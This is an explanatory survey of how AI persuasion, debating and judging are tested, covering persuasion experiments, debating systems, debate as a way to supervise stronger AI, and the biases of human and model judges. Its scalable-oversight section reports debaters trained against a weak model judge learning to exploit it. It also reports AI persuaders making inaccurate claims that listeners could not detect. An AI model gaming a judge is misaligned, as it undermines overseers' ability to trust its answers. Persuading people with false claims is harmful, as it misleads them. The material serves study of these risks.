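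Which AI score to use depends on the purpose of the test. The unrestricted score is the better guide to what a campaign would get from using AI, since a campaign has no reason to slow its chatbot down. The restricted score is more informative about skill at choosing and wording arguments, and on that score the AI and the best debaters were level.

### Months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again. In the three studies of political attitudes, 2,782 people responded, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still 1.5 pp ahead. In the charity study, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much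 they gave.

The researchers registered the main studies in advance, but not the follow-up. Still, the small remaining effect is some evidence against the objection that people change their ratings only to please the researchers, since they would have little reason to keep doing so ten months later. The result also counts against the idea that AI overwhelms people with claims that they forget sooner than a person's arguments, because at least as large a share of the original effect remained for AI as for human persuaders.

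An effect of 1.9 percentage points after a single conversation could matter in a close election if a campaign could hold enough conversations. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but nobody in these studies discussed the same issue with an AI every week.

### Outside the experiment

All the conversations were in text, between strangers, with participants who had volunteered and were paid. A friend or a family doctor may be far more persuasive than any of the people tested. The chat software also slowed the human persuaders. They could not paste in prepared answers, which kept AI-written text out of their messages, and they could not start typing until their partner had replied. These restrictions matter more than usual because much of the AI's lead came from throughput.

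Paying participants also ensured that they engaged with the AI. David Rand, one of the senior researchers on the election experiments, told Waldron that chatbots can persuade people only if they engage with them. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, suggests that 14 minutes of "sincere engagement" may be more than most people normally give to opposing views.

Tadepalli argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using AI with visible results if it were as persuasive in ordinary life as it is in experiments, but finds no evidence of this. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Private conversations leave few public traces, so a modest effect could easily go unnoticed, though a large one would be harder to miss.

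### Facts that listeners can't check

Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), calls fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". If AI has to produce evidence to change minds, it has no secret technique for controlling them, and reality limits what it can convince people of. He had made a similar case about the 2025 experiments, comparing language models to books, which have always been able to persuade people and contain lies.

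This is less reassuring because listeners seemed unable to tell good evidence from bad. Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract claims from the conversations and check them against web searches. They compared the share of inaccurate claims with how strongly listeners felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship. Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

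The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. If listeners had discounted false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. People may well have been responding to what looked like evidence, but they could not have checked dozens of claims in a quarter of an hour.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A long message full of plausible statistics is hard to classify, because it gives reasons that few listeners will have time to inspect. As Rand points out to Waldron, an argument whose claims are all accurate can still mislead by leaving out what matters.

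Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of persuasive AI will depend less on its audience than on the companies that build it and the people who use it. They say one of the most important questions their results raise is whether safeguards can keep up. Some of the models they tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate, so a persuasive AI need not be inaccurate. But a campaign that cares only about results would have little reason to pay for accuracy if voters can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

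Stafford expects people to lose trust in models that keep getting things wrong. That could happen over years of use, but a single conversation with an unidentified partner can't test it. Somebody would also have to discover the errors, and listeners in these experiments mostly didn't. He also points out that in an election, people persuaded by one side will probably hear from the other. In the experiments, only the listener could dispute the AI's claims, whereas a debater faces an opponent whose job is to find the weak ones.

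## What does winning a debate show?

In a formal debate, two speakers argue opposite sides of a *motion*, such as "We should subsidise preschools", in speeches of fixed length, and each has to answer the other's arguments. Onlookers decide who won, so neither speaker has to convince the other. Equal speaking time stops an AI from simply saying more than its opponent, as AI did against champion debaters in one-to-one chats. But a win can mean several things, because onlookers may favour the speaker who changed their minds, the one who taught them the most or the one who argued more skilfully, and any of these speakers could be wrong.

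### Project Debater

IBM started work on a debating machine in 2012, years before anyone could simply ask a language model for a speech. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, describe the result, Project Debater, which had four main parts:

1. *Argument mining* searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that made a claim about the motion or gave evidence. Neural networks ranked the sentences and worked out which side each one supported.
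2. A *knowledge base* held general arguments, written or edited by people, that suit many debates. For a motion to ban something, it could supply the argument that bans create black markets.
3. The *rebuttal* part listed claims the opponent might make. During the debate, it checked a transcript of the opponent's speech for those claims and chose replies to them.
4. The *construction* part removed repetition, grouped the remaining arguments by theme and fitted them into a template for each speech.

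Project Debater could rebut only claims it had anticipated, apart from stock replies to words such as "harmful". Across 78 test motions, rebuttal made up about 14% of its text. It could also misunderstand the topic. In a debate on whether to increase the use of artificial insemination, it offered arguments about livestock.

On 11 February 2019, Project Debater debated preschool subsidies in San Francisco against Harish Natarajan, a grand finalist at the 2016 world universities championships. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, then each gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute summary. Project Debater called subsidies an important way to help the poorest people. Natarajan replied that they would not deal with the root causes of poverty and were a "politically motivated giveaway" to middle-class families, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a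 win* (2019).

The audience voted before and after the debate, and the winner was whoever gained more votes. Support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. Yet 58% of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, compared with only 20% for Natarajan, according to Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019). IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that the machine had also done well on this question in June 2018, after it debated space exploration with the Israeli champion Noa Ovadia.

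The two results from 2019 are compatible, because someone could learn a lot from Project Debater's argument and still vote for Natarajan's. Project Debater argued that preschools produce better students and help to lower crime, while Natarajan argued that the money could do more good elsewhere (Synced, 2019).

The vote is also weaker evidence for Natarajan than it looks. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could win over at most the 21% of the audience who didn't already agree with it, whereas Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Suppose each speaker converted a quarter of the people who started on the other side. Project Debater would lose about 20 points (a quarter of 79) and gain about 3 (a quarter of 13), leaving 62.5% for subsidies and 29.5% against, which is almost exactly what happened. Two equally persuasive speakers could therefore have produced the same totals, though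 Natarajan may well have been more persuasive. To tell the difference, the organisers would have to report how many people switched in each direction.

A single debate is a poor test, so Slonim and colleagues also had online workers rate opening speeches on the 78 motions without knowing who had written them. Project Debater beat every other automatic system, including one built on the early language model GPT-2, and came close to expert human debaters but scored significantly lower. In a second test, the raters read two of its speeches with a human expert's speech in between. On 50 of the motions, they gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". However, the expert was replying to another person's opening speech, so nobody in this test was attacking the machine's arguments.

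### Recorded debates with identical speakers

The San Francisco match inspired a proposal to replace the Turing test. The Next Platform's *Modernizing The Turing Test For 21st Century AI*, published later in 2019, argues that Turing's conversations are unrepeatable and that most people aren't qualified to question a modern AI. It suggests having viewers watch recorded debates instead. The test would measure "effectiveness", meaning how well an AI can get people to do something or change their minds. It explicitly would not measure intelligence, on the grounds that nobody knows how to do that reliably even with people.

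Testers would record three debates on each topic: one between two people, one between two copies of the AI, and one between a person and the AI. They would then turn each recording into a video in which both speakers have the same face, voice and clothes, so that viewers don't favour a speaker for their accent, age or looks. Each viewer would state an opinion on the topic before the video and say afterwards whether it had changed. Finally, the viewer would guess whether each speaker was a human or an AI.

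The first two debates are controls. The debate between two people shows how often viewers take a person for a machine, and how far opinions move when no AI is involved. If viewers call 40% of the human speakers machines, calling the AI a machine 45% of the time is little evidence that they can recognise it. The debate between two copies of the AI shows whether viewers can recognise it without a person for comparison. Because the two speakers are equally skilled, this debate also shows whether one side of the topic is easier to argue.

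The proposal has clear advantages over a live match. Thousands of people can watch the same performance, and asking two questions allows for an AI that viewers easily identify but still find convincing. If viewers took the AI for a human more often than they took the person for one, that would be, in the proposal's words, "a whole different game". This has since happened with GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's text conversations.

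The design still needs at least one more recording, in which the person and the AI swap sides, because the AI might win a single debate by having the easier side. The identical speakers also remove some of the skill along with the bias, since a good human debater uses pauses and emphasis that a synthetic voice may not reproduce.

### DeepDebater and its judges

Language models have made debating systems much easier to build. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) reports that the best versions of *Agent4Debate*, which combines several model-based agents, did as well as or better than the people in a competition with ten human debaters. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, who spoke their arguments aloud and may have lost points for language because of verbal tics and transcription errors. *R-Debater* (2025) reports that members of a university debating association chose its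 system's statements 76% of the time, but all the alternatives came from other AI systems.

The most ambitious of these systems is DeepDebater, which Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) present in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*. It is built for American policy debate, a school and college activity in which two teams give a total of eight speeches and cross-examine each other. Debaters support their claims with "cards", each containing a quotation from a published source, a citation and a short summary. DeepDebater draws on more than three million cards from real tournaments.

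It builds a case by dividing the work among teams of agents that all run on a small language model, GPT-4.1-mini. One team proposes a plan. Others look for cards to show that a problem exists, that current policy won't solve it and that the plan would. Further teams add benefits, each with a chain of evidence from the present situation to the final result. Within a team, some agents search and write while another criticises the draft, and they repeat this until the critic approves the draft or they reach a set limit.

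The agents for the opposing side then read the finished case and prepare several kinds of attack. They might argue that the plan is off topic, that it would cause a new disaster, that another policy would work better or that the plan's underlying philosophy is wrong. For every later speech, the agents receive the full transcript so far. This is a considerable advance on Project Debater, which had to match what it heard against a list of expected claims.

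In one of their two main tests of DeepDebater, Roush and colleagues asked five experienced debate coaches to rate three of its arguments and three by people on the same topic. The coaches, who didn't know which were which, gave DeepDebater's arguments an average of 4.32 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.65 for the human arguments, and also preferred them for factual accuracy. However, they rated separate parts of a case rather than judging a debate.

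For the second test, the researchers ran 20 simulated debates in which DeepDebater faced opening cases or first attacks written by people. Google's Gemini model and Claude judged the same transcripts, and gave DeepDebater 17 and 16 wins respectively. The paper also reports an 83% win rate with GPT-4.1 as judge, but no whole number of wins out of 20 gives 83%. The people who wrote the opposing material weren't there to defend it, so these debates lacked the human rebuttals that make real debate difficult.

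A win from an automatic judge is weaker evidence than one from human judges. In a tournament, the human judge's decision settles who won, whereas Gemini's decision is useful only if it correctly predicts what a human judge would have decided. Models may also have preferences that people don't share. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found strong biases in the model judges they used for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, including one towards longer arguments. They limited the length of the speeches and ran every judgement twice, swapping the order of the debaters the second time. Agreement between Gemini and Claude helps only a little, since both could be biased towards the same dense pages of evidence. DeepDebater may be excellent, but 20 debates without a live opponent or a human judge aren't enough evidence to call it "superpersuasive".

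### Matches against people in 2026

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *This House Debates AI*. They entered Llama 3.1 405B in 100 six-turn debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated every debate without knowing who the debaters were. Llama won 51.2% of the time and came sixth out of 21 on average score.

Raters generally scored Llama higher than the people for clarity, confidence and formality. It matched them on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing the arguments were, so its near tie doesn't seem to come only from a polished style. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were only five debates per person on average. Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model, so current systems would probably do better.

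Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether a person or Llama had argued it. This suggests that judging who debated better and being persuaded are closely connected, but it doesn't show which leads to the other.

In a more recent public match, held in Beijing in October 2026, two teams debated whether people still need to learn programming. Each team had two doctoral students and two AI agents, according to *AI辩手嘴皮子有多厉害* (2026), an article in the newspaper 北京日报 (Beijing Daily). The article reports no winner, but because both teams were mixed, a win by either would not show how much its AI agents had contributed.

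### Does the better debater tend to be right?

A motion about preschool subsidies has no agreed answer, so researchers testing whether debate favours the truth use questions that have one. Their interest comes from a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two such systems argue against each other. The proposal depends on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute.

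Khan and colleagues tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued before a judge who had not, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The debaters had three rounds and could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement called *consultancy*. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Its speeches could be twice as long as a debater's, so judges received about the same amount of text either way.

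The table shows the percentage of questions that the judges answered correctly.

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and picking the one a judge would probably like best. This made the model judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. An adviser with the wrong answer can avoid the passages that contradict it, but an opposing debater has good reason to quote them.

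Evidence from one-sided persuasion also shows why the opponent matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones if people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only among people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders.

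Still, comparing debate with consultancy may make debate look better than it is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticised consultancy as a benchmark. Its adviser is wrong half the time, far more often than most people would tolerate, and a judge might do as well with a reliable adviser as with a debate.

The verified quotations were also essential. Khan and colleagues say that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent another version of the story and the judge could not tell. Few real disputes can be settled from one short text that both sides have read.

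### Replications and failures

Results from other experiments vary, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 didn't help judges answer reading comprehension questions, but a 2023 experiment with human debaters found a benefit when the judge couldn't see the text. When the debaters have no information that the judge lacks, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. In debates about coding and reasoning problems, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is plausible because a debater has to notice an opponent's mistake to point it out.

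Debate can help with more contentious questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, while language models told to act as particular kinds of people reached up to 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment on little-known facts about science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or merely supported early research. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with no privileged access to the answer and no verified quotations.

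Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with one adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This supports debate, but less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. Its final score was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The much higher scores in Khan and colleagues' study may be due in large part to the verified quotations, although they also trained their judges and selected the best.

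Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The same debate transcript can evidently help one judge and mislead another.

In both experiments, judges' confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after reading a finished debate, Khan and colleagues' were right 94% of the time and Carro and colleagues' 74%. Combining several judges' verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges in a group vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the question barely improved accuracy.

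Debate helped judges most when the debaters knew more than the judges and could show them evidence they had reason to trust. Even then, a win is only evidence that an answer is right. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' study chose the wrong answer after a debate, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

Debaters may also argue better for some answers because they believe them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports this for subjective questions. If it also holds for factual questions, it would favour the truth when a model's belief is correct, but an error when both debaters are copies of a mistaken model.

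It is unclear how far these results carry over to more powerful systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

Another problem is that training debaters to win rewards whatever the judge accepts. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which debaters were trained against a weaker model judge. The debaters improved accuracy on mathematical problems but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

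## How reliably can a social performance be judged?

A candidate's score can change even if its ability stays the same. A different judge might have preferred the other debater, a different counterpart might have asked easier questions, and the candidate might have done better on a second try. Testers have to allow for this variation before concluding that one candidate is better than another, or that a machine has matched people.

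### Judges, conversations and candidates

In 1912, Starch and Elliott found that teachers' marks for identical exam papers differed by dozens of points. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews this and later research. In a British clinical exam for doctors, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In another study, 28 people marked programming work using the same scoring guide and hardly agreed with one another. They were inconsistent even when they marked the same work again. Structured job interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, so a fixed guide does seem to help there, but it doesn't guarantee agreement.

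Conversations also differ in difficulty. Mroczka's ChatGPT-assisted candidates, for example, did far better on copied questions than on original ones. A tester who held only a few interviews could mistake luck with the questions for ability.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question well one time and badly the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing AI tests, two evaluations of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

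Extra judges reduce only the error that comes from judges. Suppose a tester holds *c* conversations and has *j* different judges score each one. The standard error, which is roughly how far the average score will typically be from the result of an endless test, is:

√(*V* / *c* + *W* / *cj*)

*V* is the variance between conversations, including the candidate's good and bad days, and *W* is the variance between judges of the same conversation. If the standard deviations are 10 and 15 points, *V* is 100 and *W* is 225. Asking 25 judges to score one conversation then gives a standard error of 10.4 points. Spreading the same number of verdicts over 25 conversations, with one judge each, reduces it to 3.6.

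To find out how much of *V* comes from the candidate, the tester can repeat the same conversation with a scripted counterpart. This is easier with a program than with a person, because the tester can restart a program with no memory of the last attempt.

### How many verdicts are enough?

If a machine passes in half of 100 independent verdicts, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, so the result is 50% plus or minus about 10 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many verdicts. Smaller tests are less precise. DeepDebater's 17 wins in 20 simulated debates are compatible with a true win rate from about 64% to 95%, before allowing for bias in the judge.

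Now suppose a tester wants to tell a pass rate of 55% from one of 50%. By convention, the tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). The number of independent verdicts needed is:

(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

This number applies when comparing one machine with a fixed rate of 50%. Comparing two machines whose true rates are 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 verdicts on each.

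Verdicts from the same judge are not fully independent, because a suspicious judge will tend to be suspicious every time. If each judge gives *m* verdicts that correlate at *r*, the tester has to multiply the number of verdicts needed under independence by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the test needs about 1,490 verdicts from 149 judges. Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave four verdicts each, so the same correlation would require 30% more verdicts than independence would.

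The same applies when a tester asks a model one question many times and counts every answer as separate evidence. Miller (2024) worked out how to correct for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. According to *evalci*, the corrected standard error can be more than three times the usual one. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to having a ninth as much independent data.

### Agreement beyond chance

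Two judges who agree 70% of the time may sound fairly reliable, but they would agree on many cases by guessing. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Here *a* is the proportion of cases on which the two judges agree and *e* is the proportion expected by chance. If each judge passes half the candidates at random, both will pass a quarter of them and both will fail another quarter, so *e* is 0.5. With 70% agreement, κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A κ of 0 means the judges agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

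Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all cases fall into one category, because a judge can then get a high agreement rate by almost always choosing that category. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compares a researcher's and a language model's judgments of whether an AI had been sycophantic, or overly agreeable, in spoken conversations. They agreed 94.7% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.64. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement.

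Testers can also hide disagreement by combining several people's verdicts into one. If eight people think the first debater won and seven think the second did, the combined verdict favors the first. A machine judge that picks the first debater then counts as fully matching "the human verdict", though nearly half the people disagree with it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that when people are divided, combined verdicts often make machine judges appear to match or surpass them. Testers should therefore report results separately for cases where people agree and cases where they don't.

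### From wins to ratings

Tournaments often turn wins and losses into ratings, using a formula that Arpad Elo developed for chess. The expected score of player A against player B, which is A's chance of winning if draws are impossible, is:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>) / 400))

In the Elo system, player A's expected score against player B is *E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)), where *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub> are their ratings. If A leads by 100 points, *E* is about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%. After each game, A's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the adjustment. If *K* is 20, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for winning and loses about 13 for losing.

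Ratings can look more precise than they are. If two candidates play each other 100 times and win 50 games each, the margin of error is 10 percentage points, so either could really be about 70 rating points ahead. The rating formula also assumes that each candidate is equally strong against every opponent, so it can't represent three negotiators where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### How well can judges tell people from machines?

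Zhang and colleagues compared human and AI judges in a six-task imitation study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. In most tests, a judge saw a finished response, such as a caption or a conversation, and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. Half the responses came from each. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study's preprint, gives the results by task. The table shows the percentage of responses that the judges classified correctly.

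| Task | People judging human responses | People judging AI responses | AI judging human responses | AI judging AI responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 67 | 46 | 72 | 83 |
| Associating words | 58 | 47 | – | – |
| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 65 | 67 |
| Estimating colours | 55 | 61 | – | – |
| Detecting objects | 53 | 63 | 90 | 72 |
| Predicting attention | 63 | 50 | 79 | 80 |

People did only slightly better than guessing, averaging 53% to 58% across the two kinds of response. The AI judges in the table were simple classifiers the researchers trained on labelled examples from the same tasks. These classifiers also did much better than people on word association, but worse on colours.

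Training gave the classifiers a large advantage. When retrained on only as many examples as people saw in a separate experiment with feedback, they did worse than people on captions and colours and about as well on conversation. Classifiers that had to detect unfamiliar AI systems did slightly worse than people on conversation, though they judged single sentences while people read the whole exchange. A trained judge may therefore need retraining whenever a new model comes out.

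BlenderBot, an older chatbot, was the hardest system for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. People judged it human 67% of the time when it talked to another AI, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. Judges' accuracy also varied by topic, from 60% for conversations on technology to 53% for those on music.

Attempts to find or produce better human judges had little success. Feedback during practice brought no statistically significant improvement. A group of 33 AI experts recognised more of the machine responses than other people did but were no better at recognising human ones.

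Letting judges ask their own questions made much more difference. In a live test, they questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo through a phone app and identified both correctly every time. They could ask about personal matters or provoke the model into refusing an unsafe request, whereas judges of finished conversations could use only what the participants happened to say. In a follow-up with 28 people and 188 trials, judges were no longer always right against a Llama 3 model with its safeguards disabled. These models were old by 2026, but the contrast shows that results from people who read transcripts don't necessarily apply to people who ask the questions.

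Machines are not always better judges than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on spoken dialogues without training them for the task. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several labelled most dialogues as human. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%.

### Language models as judges of debate and negotiation

An *LLM judge* is a language model that scores a candidate's performance. It can score thousands of transcripts cheaply, so researchers have checked how closely its scores match people's.

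In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues tested 23 models as judges of opening debate speeches. They used 631 speeches from research on IBM's Project Debater, including 152 by expert human debaters. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5. To compare a model with a person, the researchers took pairs of human raters, replaced one person in each pair with the model and recalculated kappa.

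By this measure, some models agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and Qwen-72B agreed with them even more closely. Larger models generally did better than very small ones, although OpenAI's o3, an advanced reasoning model at the time, did relatively poorly. The researchers also compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking by average human score. The two measures sometimes gave different results: a small Llama model had a higher kappa than a much larger one but ranked the speeches less accurately, because kappa also depends on whether a judge uses high and low scores as often as people do.

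Strong models tended to score speeches lower than people did, especially speeches written by machines. Qwen-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 on average, close to the score people gave, but it gave speeches by the early model GPT-2 about 1.5, nearly two points lower than people did. A tester who used its scores could rank two candidates correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

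Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches. All five judges they chose for this test rated these above the human experts' speeches. No people rated the new speeches, so this doesn't show that an audience would agree. The human speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs and a clear structure, so some of the preference may be for writing over speech. The study also covered only opening speeches, and a judge that can rate those may still be poor at judging how well debaters answer each other's arguments.

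Other studies suggest that LLM judges do best when rating features that are visible in the text. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and machine ratings of persuasive conversations, using a version of kappa that treats near misses as partial agreement. Kappa was 0.94 for calls to action and 0.90 for named sources and numbers, but 0.58 for appeals to morals and values.

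Agreement varied more for negotiations. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro identified appeals to fairness reasonably well (κ = 0.66) but was much worse at recognising when negotiators had recovered from a misunderstanding (κ = 0.12). It reported such recoveries in 47.5% of rounds, while people reported them in 15%. Claude Opus 4.6, using a more specialised guide, reached only 0.30 on the same question. These figures come from just 40 rounds, but the gap is large, and recovering from a misunderstanding is a more direct sign of social skill than mentioning fairness.

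Averaging ratings over many responses can make an unreliable judge more useful. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and LLM judges' ratings of how models behaved. For single responses, the two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.14 and 0.60, depending on the trait. They agreed considerably better when averaged across many responses from each model. An LLM judge may therefore be reliable enough to compare two models over hundreds of conversations, but not to decide whether an applicant passes a single interview.

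Low agreement between an LLM judge and people can reflect disagreement among the people themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026), an LLM judge's scores for consistency and cooperation correlated with five people's scores at only 0.55 and 0.59, about as well as the people agreed with each other.

### Length, order and familiar style

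Many LLM judges prefer longer answers, which could be because longer answers contain more. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for content with two comparisons: a good answer against a padded version of it, and a complete answer against a shortened one. A judge that relied only on length would choose the longer text both times. Three of the five judges tended to prefer padding, while Claude slightly preferred the unpadded text. All five could usually recognise the complete answer, so length biased their judgement but was not its only basis.

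One remedy is to estimate statistically how much of a win rate is due to length and remove that part. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites evidence that this brought model rankings closer to those based on people's votes. But long messages were a large part of how AI changed more minds than champion debaters did, so adjusting for length there would remove a real effect along with the judge's bias.

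The order of the answers also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and favoured the second position in 83% of the 329 comparisons where swapping the order affected the verdict. So a tester can't measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from every later result.

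A judge can be very consistent and still be biased by the order of the options. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 identical comparisons and got the same winner 98.6% of the time, but reversing the order changed the winner in almost 9% of cases. Larger models tend to have less of this bias. In an audit of 21 judges, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that the first position's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. More than half the judges moved at least four places in the rankings from one benchmark to another, so a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on another.

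Running each comparison in both orders cancels a judge's steady preference for one position, but it doubles the number of judgements and doesn't remove other biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the criteria in a scoring guide also affected judges' scores. Varying that order changed which answer ranked first in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the least biased judge. However, varying the order didn't necessarily bring the scores much closer to people's.

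LLM judges may also favour their own answers. This bias is hard to establish because a strong model may prefer its own answer simply because it is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges also make more mistakes on hard questions. It therefore asks whether a judge chooses its own inferior answer more often than a similarly inferior one from an equally capable model.

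*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answers to medical questions with how other judges rank the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did. Removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the effect, and revealing who had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, got a different result using a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. When judges didn't know who had made a selection, they showed no preference for their own. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered it, even when the label was false. The two studies are consistent if judges respond to familiar style when there is text to read and to labels when there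 are any. In that case, removing labels would remove only part of the bias.

People are also biased by who they think is speaking. In *A moral Turing test*, participants agreed less with moral judgements they believed came from AI, whether or not those judgements actually did.

A panel of judges can average out individual quirks, but not preferences its members share. Sternlicht and colleagues found that combining three weak judges slightly improved their ranking of speeches, while combining strong ones had no effect. Asking judges to explain their scores helped most of the larger models a little and made some smaller ones worse. Choosing judges from different companies is sensible because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that models may favour the work of others in their own family. The most dependable remedy is to have people judge a sample of the same performances, because this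 can reveal biases nobody thought to look for.

### One success or every success?

An average score can also hide how often a candidate fails. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants, which the researchers built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

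The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The gap was much larger for weaker models, up to 80 percentage points. They could solve something in almost every family of questions, but not reliably.

These were single questions, not conversations, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the figures don't transfer directly to social tasks, but the same arithmetic applies. A receptionist program that handles 97% of visitors properly will get through 20 visitors without a mistake only 54% of the time, if its mistakes are independent (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). If instead it always fails with certain visitors, such as those who mumble, it will get through 20 visitors without a mistake more often but will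 keep failing the same people.

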